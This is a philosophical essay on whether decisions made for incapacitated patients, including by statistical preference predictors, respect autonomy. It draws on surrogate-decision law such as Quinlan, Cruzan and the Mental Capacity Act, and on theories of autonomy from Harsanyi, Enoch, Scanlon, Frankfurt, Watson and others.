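# What respecting autonomy requires of systems that decide in a person's place

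## What does it mean to decide in someone's place?

Deciding in someone's place means making a choice that belongs to another person who cannot make it or has handed it over. Guardians do this for adults in their charge, and trustees do it with other people's money. Medicine has the most developed rules, because illness often leaves people unable to choose when a decision is urgent. In the United States, at least 70% of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020). A relative usually decides for the others, together with the doctors.

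Most people think a decision made in a patient's place can still respect the patient, but not if a doctor simply imposes her own taste. They disagree about whether respect requires matching what the person would prefer or relying on reasons the person would accept as good ones. In ordinary cases both views lead to the same treatment, which may be why relatives and courts have seldom had to choose between them. Software makes the question harder to avoid, because a program can predict what someone would choose without containing information about why.

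### Informing, predicting and deciding

A surgeon who explains to a woman the risks of an operation, and of the drugs that might replace it, is informing her choice. Her sister, who guesses that she will take the drugs, is predicting it. The woman still makes the choice herself, and a wrong guess has no effect on her treatment. Now suppose that the woman is unconscious and the surgeon asks the sister what the woman would have wanted. The sister makes the same guess, and the surgeon cancels the operation. Her guess has determined the woman's treatment, even if she thinks she only gave an opinion.

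The prediction took the place of the woman's decision because people acted on it without putting it to her or weighing it against anything else they knew about her. The prediction itself did not have to change or become more accurate. How far a prediction replaces a person's decision is a matter of degree. A surgeon might treat the sister's guess as one consideration among several and still make the decision. A hospital that always follows a program's output has in effect handed the choice over to it, whatever the manufacturer calls the product. A stand-in system is software whose output replaces or largely settles a choice that belongs to a particular person. A patient preference predictor is a proposed statistical tool that estimates a patient's treatment choice from the choices of similar people. It becomes a stand-in system when the ward acts on its estimate without considering anything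 else.

When a patient can answer, the way to find out what they want is to ask them. Some people need help to answer, under arrangements lawyers call supported decision-making, but they still make the choice themselves.

### When a patient cannot decide

Doctors must therefore first establish whether the patient can choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* defines capacity as the ability to make one's own medical decisions, and traces the idea to the rise of informed consent in the second half of the twentieth century. Once patients had a right to accept or refuse treatment, clinicians needed a fair way to tell who could exercise it. Most accounts list four abilities: to communicate a choice, to understand the relevant facts, to appreciate that those facts apply to oneself, and to reason about the options. Clinicians judge capacity decision by decision,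 so a patient may be able to refuse a blood test but unable to weigh up chemotherapy. Some writers and jurisdictions use "competence" to mean much the same thing.

Philosophers often assume that a decision made with capacity is autonomous, but according to the encyclopedia entry, the link between capacity and autonomy remains an open question. This is because clinicians and lawyers developed the notion of capacity largely without help from theories of autonomy, which were too abstract to use with patients and would have disqualified too many people from making their own decisions.

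A person who expects to lose capacity can leave instructions, called an advance directive. Some directives only name a surrogate to decide for the person. Others, often called living wills, set out which treatments the person would want or refuse. But the philosopher Dan Brock points out in *Surrogate Decision-Making* that most patients have no directive when a decision is needed, and that many directives are too vague to apply. For instance, a doctor can't tell whether a refusal of "extraordinary measures" covers antibiotics. The surrogate then needs a standard to decide by, and law and medical ethics supply two.

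Substituted judgment requires a surrogate to decide as the patient would have decided, while the best interests standard requires the surrogate to choose what is best for the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* ties substituted judgment to respect for autonomy and best interests to beneficence, the duty to do people good. Ranking autonomy first leads to the orthodox order, in which the surrogate follows the advance directive if there is one, otherwise uses substituted judgment, and falls back on best interests only when nobody knows enough about the patient to work out what they would have chosen. *Surrogate Decision-Making in Carceral Healthcare* (2026) still gives surrogates the same three steps.

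In practice, a surrogate who falls back on best interests asks what most reasonable people would choose. Brock defends this only on the ground that the surrogate has no information about how this patient differs from most people. Someone who has never had capacity, such as an infant, has no earlier wishes to reconstruct, so best interests is the only standard left. The hard cases are those where both standards apply and conflict. Brock describes a patient with dementia who no longer recognises her family but enjoys watching television, and who now has pneumonia. Years earlier, she said that she would want no life-sustaining treatment in such a state. Her earlier judgement counts against giving her antibiotics, but her present interests count in favour, and Brock reports no consensus on which should win.

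### How the standards took shape

Modern American law on deciding in a patient's place begins with *In Re Quinlan* (1976), a Supreme Court of New Jersey case. Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 22, was on a respirator in a persistent vegetative state, and her father sought authority to end the treatment. Witnesses recalled her saying, about other people's terminal illnesses, that she would not want such measures for herself. The court found these remarks too "remote and impersonal" to carry much weight. It still allowed her guardian and family to give their best judgment on whether she would refuse the treatment, and added that the overwhelming majority of people would refuse it in her circumstances.

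State courts then took different approaches, which the U.S. Supreme Court surveyed in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990). In 1977 the highest court of Massachusetts applied substituted judgment to a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability, asking what he would have decided about chemotherapy. In 1981 New York's highest court thought it unrealistic to ask this about a man who had been incompetent all his life. In 1988 a California court allowed a conservator to stop tube feeding, but conceded that a right to choose that survives incompetence is "a legal fiction at best".

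Nancy Cruzan had been unconscious since a car crash in 1983. She had once told a housemate that she would not want to go on living unless she could do so "at least halfway normally". Missouri's courts would let her parents stop her feeding only on clear and convincing evidence of her wishes, and the state's supreme court ruled that this conversation did not meet that standard. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution permits such a strict standard, partly because a wrong decision to continue treatment can still be corrected, unlike a wrong decision to stop it.

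Between the two cases, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock worked out the general theory, first in a 1986 article and then in the book *Deciding for Others* (1989). *Grounds for surrogate decision-making in Japanese clinical practice* (2021) credits the book with the ordered list of standards that bioethicists now treat as orthodox. Most statutes adopt this list, according to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* (2020), though surrogates often depart from it in practice.

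England and Wales use a best-interests standard instead. Under section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests, and the government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* state that this is not a test of substituted judgment. The decision-maker must still consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence their decision, and anything else they would have taken into account. The Act does not rank these factors. A valid advance refusal of treatment is a separate matter and binds the doctors. *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013) was the first case under the Act to reach the UK Supreme Court. A lower court judge had assumed that David James, a gravely ill musician, would want what a reasonable person would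 want. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning, as a commentary for The Hastings Center records, and held that the test considers matters "from the patient's point of view". Decision-makers under the Act must therefore consider many of the same questions as they would under substituted judgment, but they may still choose something the patient would not have chosen.

### Reasons and evidence

Autonomy is a person's governing of their own life by their own judgement. The word also refers to each person's claim on others to respect this. Brock (1996), in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, divides autonomy into two parts: making the decision oneself, and having it accord with one's own preferences and values. A patient who cannot choose has lost the first part, except to the extent that she picked her own surrogate. Others can still respect the second part,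 but her preferences may not match her values.

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whatever led to it. Two people who prefer the train to the plane share a preference, even if one loves the scenery and the other has misread the fares. A reason is a consideration that someone treats as counting for or against an option, and the ground of a decision is the reason the decision-maker actually relies on.

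Evidence is different again. It makes a claim more likely to be true, including a claim about what a person wants. If a man refused a ventilator two years ago, his medical record is evidence that he would refuse one today. But if a doctor could ask him why, he would not cite the record. He might talk about his last stay in intensive care, or about his wife. He would also be unlikely to answer that most men of his age and diagnosis refuse, although that is evidence about him too, and may be rather good.

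The same fact can be both evidence of what a patient would want and a reason to accept someone else's decision, which makes the two roles easy to confuse. In *Quinlan*, the court mentioned what most people would likely choose to explain why society should accept the family's conclusion. A statistician could take the same fact as evidence that Karen Quinlan, being like most people, would have refused. Similarly, Brock observes that a health care power of attorney is evidence of whom the patient trusts and also gives that person a right to decide. A neighbour who could guess the patient's wishes equally well would not have that right.

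In the James case, a true fact about the patient was used as a doubtful reason to stop treatment. An independent specialist first advised against continuing even the existing treatment because James would never again function as a musician, but later withdrew the argument. Music had filled more than fifty years of James's life, but that does not establish that he would count its loss as a reason to stop treatment. His family, who knew better than anyone how much music meant to him, thought he would want to go on, because he enjoyed their visits and had been determined to beat his cancer.

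### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben are invented patients in the same hospital. Both are in their late sixties and unconscious after a stroke, and neither left an advance directive or named a surrogate. Each would refuse long-term ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient for months or years. Ana would refuse because she believes, on religious grounds, that people should not hold off death this way once the body has failed for good. Ben would refuse because he mistakenly believes that the bills would bankrupt his children, who would in fact owe nothing. The doctors don't know what either patient would want, or why. They enter each patient's age, sex and diagnosis into a predictor. It correctly predicts that both would refuse, and the doctors withhold the ventilator.

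According to the preference view, a decision respects autonomy if it gives the person what they prefer or would prefer. In its simplest form, the view implies that the doctors respected both patients, because each would have refused and each got what they would have chosen. This simple form has some merit. A patient who can speak does not have to justify a refusal, and doctors who started judging their patients' reasons would soon return to deciding by their own reasons.

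On the endorsed-reasons view, a decision respects autonomy only if it rests on reasons the person endorses or would endorse. A decision passes this endorsement test if the person would accept its ground as a good reason for it. If a doctor had known of Ana's faith and withheld the ventilator because of it, the decision would pass. The actual doctors withheld it because patients like her tend to refuse. That is sound evidence about Ana, but it is not her reason, and even if the predictor is right, she might or might not accept it as a ground for letting her die.

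In Ben's case the mistake comes earlier, in his own reasoning. He does care about sparing his children hardship, and would say so again. But ventilation would bring them no hardship, so his concern for them is no reason to refuse it, and he would drop the argument as soon as someone showed him who pays. He might still have refused the ventilator for some other reason, one he never had to think about because he believed the money settled the matter.

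The legal standards do not clearly separate the two patients. Under section 4 of the English Act, whoever decides must consider the beliefs that would be likely to influence the person's decision. Read literally, that covers Ben's mistake about the bills as well as Ana's faith, though the explanatory notes mention only religious beliefs. Substituted judgment has a similar gap, because Ben would have refused if he still believed his mistake, but nobody knows what he would have decided if he had been corrected. Before the stroke, he had the right to refuse because of a mistake, since an unwise decision does not by itself show a lack of capacity. But a nurse who heard him worrying about the cost could have told him the truth and asked him again. Now whoever decides for him must either act on the mistake or guess what he would have said without it.

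## Is satisfying a person's preferences enough to respect their autonomy?

A careful defender of the preference view would tell Ben's doctors to guess what he would choose if he knew who pays for the ventilator. On this version of the view, that choice is what Ben really prefers, and doctors who act on his mistake give him something he only seems to want. The economist John Harsanyi set out this idea in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), a collection edited by Sen and Williams. He began with a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that in deciding what is good or bad for a person, the ultimate criterion can only be that person's own wants and preferences. By this he meant people's true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. He distinguished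 these from the manifest preferences people show in their behaviour, some of which come from factual errors, careless reasoning or a passing strong emotion.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi later called these informed preferences and gave an example close to Ben's. Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B, which is useless against his type of pneumonia, while medicine A would work. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A, because he would want A if he knew the medical facts. Harsanyi also set aside preferences he called spurious, such as those of a man whose neurosis makes him keep washing his hands, or of someone who has talked himself into a fashionable taste.

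Harsanyi wanted to define what is good for a person, but a decision-maker can do people good without respecting them. The preference view of autonomy therefore also needs the claim that a decision-maker respects people by giving them what they would want if they were informed.

### The case for the preference view

On the preference view, doctors may not impose their own idea of a good life or a good death. Harsanyi retells a story about Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Many doctors would have judged that relief was better for him. The preference view implies that they should set that judgement aside once he has considered the facts, even if he falls unconscious the next day.

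Doctors also do not have to judge their patients' reasons. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch (2017) argues that, within limits, a patient's consent permits a blood transfusion whether she gives it out of fear of death, blind obedience to doctors, love of life or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. A defender of the preference view can fairly ask why a decision made on her behalf should have to meet a stricter test than her own.

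Finally, people's choices are evidence of their actual preferences. Economists came to favor preferences partly because anyone can observe a choice, whereas only introspection reveals happiness. A hospital could compare a predictor's guesses with what patients choose when they can speak, and count the errors.

The move from actual to informed preferences gives up part of these advantages. Harsanyi concedes that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. A doctor can come close to observing a conscious patient's informed preferences by explaining the facts and asking again, but she can't do this with Ben. Anyone who works out what people would want if they were informed also has some room to override what they do want. Qizilbash (2021), in *Informed Preference Consequentialism*, argues that a version of the informed-preference view implicitly underlies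 libertarian paternalism, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's programme of steering people towards better choices without removing any options. A defender of the informed-preference view could answer that the decision-maker should correct only people's factual beliefs and leave their aims alone.

### False beliefs

The preference view can explain what went wrong in Ben's case if it counts informed preferences rather than actual ones. Ben wants to spare his children hardship, and we can work out his informed preference by correcting one mistaken belief about the bills, without questioning that aim. The doctors who withheld his ventilator satisfied his actual preference but may have frustrated his informed one.

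Ana's case is harder. If her religious beliefs are false, her refusal also rests on an error, and a strict reading of Harsanyi's definition treats it the same way as Ben's. Doctors who were confident atheists could put her on the ventilator and claim they were giving her what she would want if she knew better. Enoch considers two unconscious patients who would both refuse a blood transfusion if awake: a Christian Scientist, on religious grounds, and a man with a terror of needles. He stipulates that neither would refuse if rational. He still finds it more troubling to give the transfusion to the Christian Scientist, because her faith is part of who she is, while the man may see his fear as something to overcome.

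The preference theorist can reply that doctors should correct only the mistakes a person would want them to correct. Ben would be glad to have the nurse tell him who pays, but Ana would not want a doctor to try to argue her out of her religion. The rule is sensible, but nobody can apply it without knowing what Ana's refusal is based on and how she regards it, and the preference view was supposed to work without that information.

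### Preferences adapted to deprivation

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In "Sour grapes", another essay in the Sen and Williams collection, the philosopher Jon Elster saw a problem here for anyone who judges a situation by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so on that measure he loses nothing by going without them. Elster used the term "adaptive preference formation" for this process, in which people come to want only what they can get, without noticing or intending the change. He distinguished it from learning about the alternatives, and from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics advised.

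Elster applied the idea to the Industrial Revolution. Suppose that villagers are content with little until industry arrives. It raises their incomes, but their hopes rise faster. They prefer their new life to the old one, and a still richer life to both, yet they are more frustrated than before. If anyone could measure and add up satisfaction, the total would have fallen, and a utilitarian would have to recommend the old life. Elster found this unacceptable. The villagers' frustration came with wants that were more their own, and he did not think that people should solve social problems with "vast doses of tranquillisers".

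Harsanyi could answer by asking what people would prefer if they knew both ways of life. Elster grants that this works when experience teaches people something, but argues that it fails when preferences follow circumstances. A farm labourer might prefer the country while he lives there, prefer the city once he has moved, and change his mind again when he goes back. He knows both lives well but still has no settled ranking for anyone to follow.

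Enoch gives a better reply in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), arguing that many preferences that look adapted are ordinary choices among poor options. A teenager who lacks the talent to be a composer and chooses philosophy over law has not adapted her preferences if she would still rather have composed. A woman who becomes a man's third wife, because the only alternative in her community is to stay unmarried, may be choosing rationally. Taking that option away without changing anything else would wrong her further. Patients, too, can get used to a condition without changing their preferences. Enoch cites Peter Railton on people with permanent colostomies, who turn out to be happier than they had expected but would still prefer to live without one.

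That reply does not cover everyone. Enoch also describes a young woman in a deeply conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and who identifies completely with this preference. The philosopher Serene Khader, whose reports the example draws on, defines adaptive preferences as deficits in flourishing that deprivation helps cause, and argues that outsiders can try to change them without disrespect. Enoch instead looks at how the preference formed. He holds that the woman's preference is not truly hers because unjust conditions that violate her rights have shaped it. He sees no failure of autonomy in a woman who makes the same sacrifice purely out of love, in a society that doesn't expect it. In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, Terlazzo (2016) judges autonomy by the options a person has rather than the one she prefers, partly to answer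 the worry that calling people's preferences adaptive disrespects them.

If Enoch or Terlazzo is right, someone who gives the woman what she prefers has not done enough to respect her autonomy. But Enoch's account also raises a problem for the endorsed-reasons view. If a relative had to decide for her and put her husband's meals first, she would accept the reason for that decision as a good one, so the decision would pass the endorsement test. Medical ethicists face a similar problem with patients. In *First among equals*, Pennings and Symons ask whether preferences based on social injustice, which may help to perpetuate it, should count as autonomous.

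### Manipulation

Manipulators shape other people's preferences on purpose, whereas adaptive preferences can form without anyone intending them. Freedom from manipulation is part of the usual philosophical definition of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that do not come from manipulative or distorting outside forces.

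The preference theorist can deal with much of this. Manipulators often mislead people or catch them in a bad state of mind, and Harsanyi's definition corrects for both. Suppose a nephew exaggerates the risks of an operation and frightens his aunt into refusing it. Her informed preference is the one she would have without his lies, and a doctor who discovered the lies would know to disregard her refusal and ask her again.

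But some interventions mislead nobody and even produce the right result. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2023), Enoch imagines a couple choosing a holiday. One partner knows that the other gives way more easily after a good dinner, so he waits until then to raise the subject. She agrees to his plan and will enjoy it more than the trip she would have picked before the meal. She may well get what her informed preference favours, but Enoch thinks this falls far short of respecting her autonomy. The fault is easier to see in a relationship where one partner settles almost everything this way. Enoch's earlier paper describes a similar case, in which we use unjust means to replace someone's bad preference with a better one. There is nothing wrong with the content of the new preference, but the person is still not fully autonomous in having it.

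Every preference has causes that the person did not choose, so a defender of preference satisfaction cannot require that preferences be free of such causes. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that a choice does not lose its value merely because heredity and environment formed the preferences behind it. Brain stimulation would destroy that value, because it cuts the choice off from what the person likes and cares about. The value of a choice therefore depends on whether it connects in the right way with the person's own psychology, and even an accurate list of the person's preferences does not show whether it does.

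### Luck and indifference

Suppose Ana would have refused a ventilator, but an administrator who has never read her file denies her one because the ward is short of them. Ana gets what she would have chosen, but the administrator did not respect her autonomy, since he would also have denied a ventilator to a patient who wanted one.

The preference theorist should reply that the decision must depend on Ana's preference as well as match it, so that she would have got the ventilator if she had wanted it. This rules out decisions that match her preference because of a coin toss or a bed shortage. It also rules out relying on the hospital's predictor, which used only her age, sex and diagnosis and would have given the same answer if she had wanted to live on a ventilator for years. It was right about her because she is typical. A predictor with enough information about each patient would not have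 this fault.

Satisfying a person's preferences without caring about the person is less of a problem than satisfying them by luck. A waiter who cares nothing for his customers still respects their choices by bringing what they order. If a hospital followed its patients' preferences only to avoid lawsuits, its managers might deserve criticism, but the patients could hardly complain that it had ignored their autonomy. However, the waiter is acting on an order, while a prediction might depend on Ana's preferences in every detail without her having decided anything.

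### Having the say and living by one's commitments

Enoch separates two values that people call autonomy. Someone has sovereignty over a matter if they have the last word on it. Non-alienation means living by one's own deep commitments. Enoch notes that Daniel Brudney and John Lantos drew this distinction in bioethics in 2011, using different terms.

Someone can violate a person's sovereignty without going against his deep commitments. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt even after he tells her that he understands the risks and wants it anyway. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but she has taken a decision that was his to make. If he would want less salt were he fully informed, her refusal satisfies his informed preference but still violates his sovereignty. She can't excuse herself by saying that he would have agreed under better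 conditions, because where he is entitled to the last word, only his actual decision counts. Enoch similarly says that rulers who governed by everyone's deep commitments but gave nobody a say would still be running a dictatorship.

Satisfying a person's actual preference can go against their own commitments. In Enoch's paper on nudging, a man is committed to a diet for the sake of his health and the people he loves, but gives in to a fancy dessert. The waiter satisfies his preference and leaves the decision to him, but the man then lives a little less by his own commitments. When a patient who is terrified of needles refuses a transfusion while conscious, his refusal carries some weight because the decision is his. Once he is unconscious, Enoch sees no serious objection to the transfusion, even though the man would refuse it if he were awake. For an unconscious Christian Scientist, the objection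 remains because the transfusion would go against a commitment she still has.

A preference theorist could use actual preferences when sovereignty is at stake and informed preferences when commitments are at stake, but something other than preferences would then have to determine which kind a decision-maker should follow. The salt and the dessert show that the right kind can differ even for the same man at the same meal.

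Ana and Ben can no longer insist on anything, and neither of them named a surrogate, so neither chose who should decide for them. They still have a claim to non-alienation. According to Enoch, hypothetical consent (what a person would agree to under stated conditions) can sometimes serve non-alienation, but it cannot replace actual consent where sovereignty is concerned.

Respecting both values separately may still not be enough. Enoch compares autonomy to knowledge, which on some accounts requires the right connection between a belief and its truth. He argues that full autonomy likewise requires having the last word, living by one's commitments, and the right connection between the two. The partner who waits until after dinner lets the other partner have the last word, and she gets a holiday that suits her, but his timing interferes with that connection.

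### What a perfect predictor would leave out

Scanlon's *The Significance of Choice* (1988) describes three kinds of value that lead people to want to choose for themselves, which help identify what they would lose if a perfectly accurate predictor chose for them. A choice has instrumental value when it makes good results more likely. Diners usually order for themselves because that is the best way to get food they will enjoy, but in an exotic restaurant a friend who knows the cuisine might order better, so this value depends on who else could choose. A choice has demonstrative value when its outcome shows something about the chooser. Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would do better at finding something she likes, because the gift will then show his feelings and his attention to her. A choice has symbolic value when losing it would mark someone as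 less competent than other people. A diner might order for himself, and eat a worse meal, to avoid advertising his ignorance.

Whether a predictor could provide the instrumental value of choosing depends on what it predicts. If it perfectly predicted what people would choose, it would reproduce their mistakes. It would order the dish a drunken diner would regret, and it would refuse Ben's ventilator because he wrongly expects his children to be billed. If it perfectly predicted informed preferences, it would usually choose better than the person would. As far as results go, people would then have little reason to keep choosing for themselves.

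The demonstrative value would largely disappear. If a program bought exactly the present Scanlon would have chosen, his wife would receive the same object, but it would no longer show that he had spent time thinking about her. Sometimes people would be glad to lose this value. Scanlon might prefer not to be the one who decides whether a job goes to his friend or to a stranger. In his later paper, he mentions Sophie, whom a guard forces to choose which of her children will live. It would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because nobody could then take the result as a sign that she loved one child more.

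The symbolic value of choosing depends on what other people are allowed to decide. Nobody expects an unconscious patient to choose, so a hospital that used a predictor for all such patients would not slight Ana. But if it predicted the choices of conscious patients with learning disabilities while asking other conscious patients, it would slight those whose choices it predicted. Scanlon similarly argues that a law restricting people for their own good is easier to justify when the tendency to choose badly is widespread, because its supporters are then not treating any particular group as inferior.

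Harsanyi offered a way to include the value of deciding for oneself in the preference view. His essay in the Sen and Williams collection answers the complaint that utilitarianism never lets people read a novel when they could be helping the poor. He replied that people value free choice for itself, so the calculation should include its value, V. If the best action would produce utility W\* and another would produce W\*\*, a person may choose the lesser one as long as W\*\* + V ≥ W\*. A hospital could likewise count a patient's wish to decide among her other preferences, using a perfect predictor to measure how strong it was. But the hospital would then have to overrule her whenever the predictor's choice was better by more than V. A father who asks his daughter for the salt wants her to accept that the decision is his, rather than count his wish for control as one more factor alongside his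 health.

Ana can no longer make that demand. A perfect predictor would not take a decision away from her or imply that she is less competent than other unconscious patients. But it would leave out something close to demonstrative value. If Ana had refused the ventilator herself, her refusal would have expressed her faith. Doctors who rely on the prediction bring about the same result without knowing about her faith. If a sister refused the ventilator for her because of that faith, the choice would not be Ana's own, but it would reflect what mattered to her.

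## When would a person endorse the reasons for a decision?

Ana may have motives besides her faith for refusing the ventilator. She may dread having a tube in her throat, hate being a burden, or still obey a mother who taught her never to make a fuss. If her sister based the decision on one of these motives, she would be relying on a fact about Ana, but perhaps one Ana would want her to ignore. Before asking whether Ana would endorse the reasons for a decision, we need to know what makes a motive her own.

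Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about when a person would endorse the reasons for a decision, mostly in debates about free will rather than about patients. Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) that any motive that moves someone to act is in one sense hers, yet addicts and victims of brainwashing seem to act without governing themselves.

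### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will* with his own 1975 criticism of it. First-order desires are desires to do or not do something. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act.

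Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts who all have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he gives in, he can say the force moving him is not his own, because he has sided against it. The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires and may be clever at getting the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. He could not stop if he tried, but Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants this desire to move him.

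On this account, the distinction between Ana's faith and her dread of tubes does not depend on whether her faith is true. If she wants her faith to settle the matter and wishes her dread had no influence, her faith is her own in a way her dread is not. The man in Enoch's example who refuses a transfusion because needles terrify him is like the unwilling addict if he wishes he could overcome his fear.

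But Frankfurt does not require people to have good grounds for siding with one desire over another. He says in a footnote that someone may form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and that these volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. A preference theorist could therefore accept his whole account by adding a second layer of preferences.

### The regress, and Watson's alternative

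Watson objected that a second-order volition is itself only a desire. A smoker may want a cigarette, want to abstain, and want the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. Nothing yet explains why this last desire should decide between the other two, and he might not care whether it is satisfied. If a third-order desire has to back it, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

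Frankfurt foresaw this and replied that a person can identify with a desire decisively. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can say that no further question arises about whether he wants to want this. Watson found the reply unhelpful. If the man merely refuses to go up another level, he stops at an arbitrary point. If his commitment gives the desire its standing, then commitment is the basic idea, and he could commit himself directly to a course of action without any higher-order desires. Frankfurt later appealed instead to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as the absence of restlessness or resistance towards a motive. Satisfaction stops the regress because it is not a further desire, but someone can also be at ease with a motive because she is too tired or beaten down to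 resist it.

Watson distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. In his examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent's face with the racquet. Neither thinks the act has even a little value for other considerations to outweigh. Upbringing can also separate what a person wants from what he values. He may recoil from divorce because he grew up thinking it wicked, though he now sees no justification for staying married. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that the person would say, when calm and not deceiving himself, define a good and defensible life. These values and the person's factual beliefs together lead to a judgement about what to do, all things considered.

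The regress does not arise in the same way for values. Someone can disown one of her values only by relying on others, and if she disowned them all at once, she would have nothing left to judge by. Buss has argued that theories of this kind still face a vicious regress and misclassify some actions. *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (Mitchell-Yellin 2014) defends Watson against her. In Buss's alternative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, people fail to govern themselves when the decisive influence on them is a mental state that tends to prevent human beings from functioning even minimally well. That might explain why a refusal that comes from severe depression seems not to be the patient's own, even if she stands by it. But doctors who used this standard would need a view about how human beings ought to function, which the endorsed-reasons account was supposed to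 keep out of their decisions.

On Frankfurt's account, a person looks at her desires and picks the one she wants to act on. Watson thinks people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, often one they had no desire for until then. His account suits decisions made for someone else. When Ana's sister decides for her, she acts on a consideration rather than on one of Ana's desires, and what matters is whether Ana would think that consideration counts in favour of refusing the ventilator.

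### Policies about what counts

Michael Bratman accepts Watson's objection to Frankfurt but keeps the idea of levels. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Structures of Agency*, a review of Bratman's collected essays, explains that he replaces higher-order desires with what he calls self-governing policies. These are general plans about how much weight to give various considerations when deciding what to do. Someone might have a policy of giving no weight to her desire for revenge. Bratman argues that such a policy is more than one competing desire among others, because plans connect different times in a person's life. When she forms a plan, she intends to carry it out herself later, and when she does, she is following through on her earlier decision.

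The reviewer doubts that a policy about a desire works as well as Bratman hopes. A vengeful person can reason from "revenge is justified" without thinking about her desire for revenge, and it is unclear why a policy about that desire would stop her.

Even so, policies about weight add something that the simpler accounts leave out. Ana and Ben might both agree that sparing one's children trouble is a reason to refuse treatment, but Ben gives it great weight, whereas Ana might give it almost none. A decision-maker who knew only which considerations each of them recognises could still make a badly wrong decision for them.

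Plans also connect a person's decisions over time. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) discusses Sartre's young man, who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He decides to stay, then changes his mind, although he has always thought that neither value outweighs the other. Bratman accepts that the man governs himself at each moment, but thinks he governs himself less well over time than if he had kept to his first decision. If he is right, a view that Ana has planned her life around for decades has a better claim to be hers than something she said on one bad afternoon, even if she meant both.

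### What if someone else put the reasons there?

All of these accounts depend on a person's current state of mind, which a manipulator could have arranged. Watson raises this point against Frankfurt in the introduction to his collection. The state in Huxley's *Brave New World* conditions its citizens to love the lives it has planned for them, and they might well have second-order volitions that they act on successfully. Watson admits in a footnote that the objection also applies to his own account, since conditioning can instil values as easily as desires.

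Frankfurt accepted this result about responsibility. If somebody deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, he says, both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. This is a plausible view of who is to blame, but it does not help with deciding in someone's place, because a guardian could train his ward to agree with him and then pass off his own decisions as respectful.

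Gerald Dworkin therefore added a condition, called procedural independence, on how people come to identify with their motives. In 1976 he wrote that a man who identifies with his motives still lacks autonomy if others have influenced him so decisively that we would not call this identification his own choice. Dworkin (1981) kept the condition in *The Concept of Autonomy*. By 1988, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he no longer thought that an autonomous person must identify with her motives, as long as she can change her preferences after reflecting without compulsion and then act on them.

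In 1991, John Christman proposed an account of autonomy centered on how a person's desires develop. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes his conditions in full. A person is autonomous in having a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. In his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman extended the test from desires to values, character traits and other states of mind.

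Suppose Ana grew up in a sect that punished its members for asking questions. She never resisted its teaching, but only because the sect had taught her not to reflect on it, so her faith fails the second condition. If she instead grew up in an ordinary parish, argued with the priest and stayed, her faith passes. If she fought her parents' religion all through her teens and came to believe it sincerely at forty, a literal reading of the first condition counts against her, because she resisted the development of her faith, at least at first. The version of Christman's test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this problem by asking whether she would reject her faith if she reflected on its origins now. Mele similarly objects that the rationality condition covers only reflection on how a desire developed. Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted to require minimal rationality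 in the present as well.

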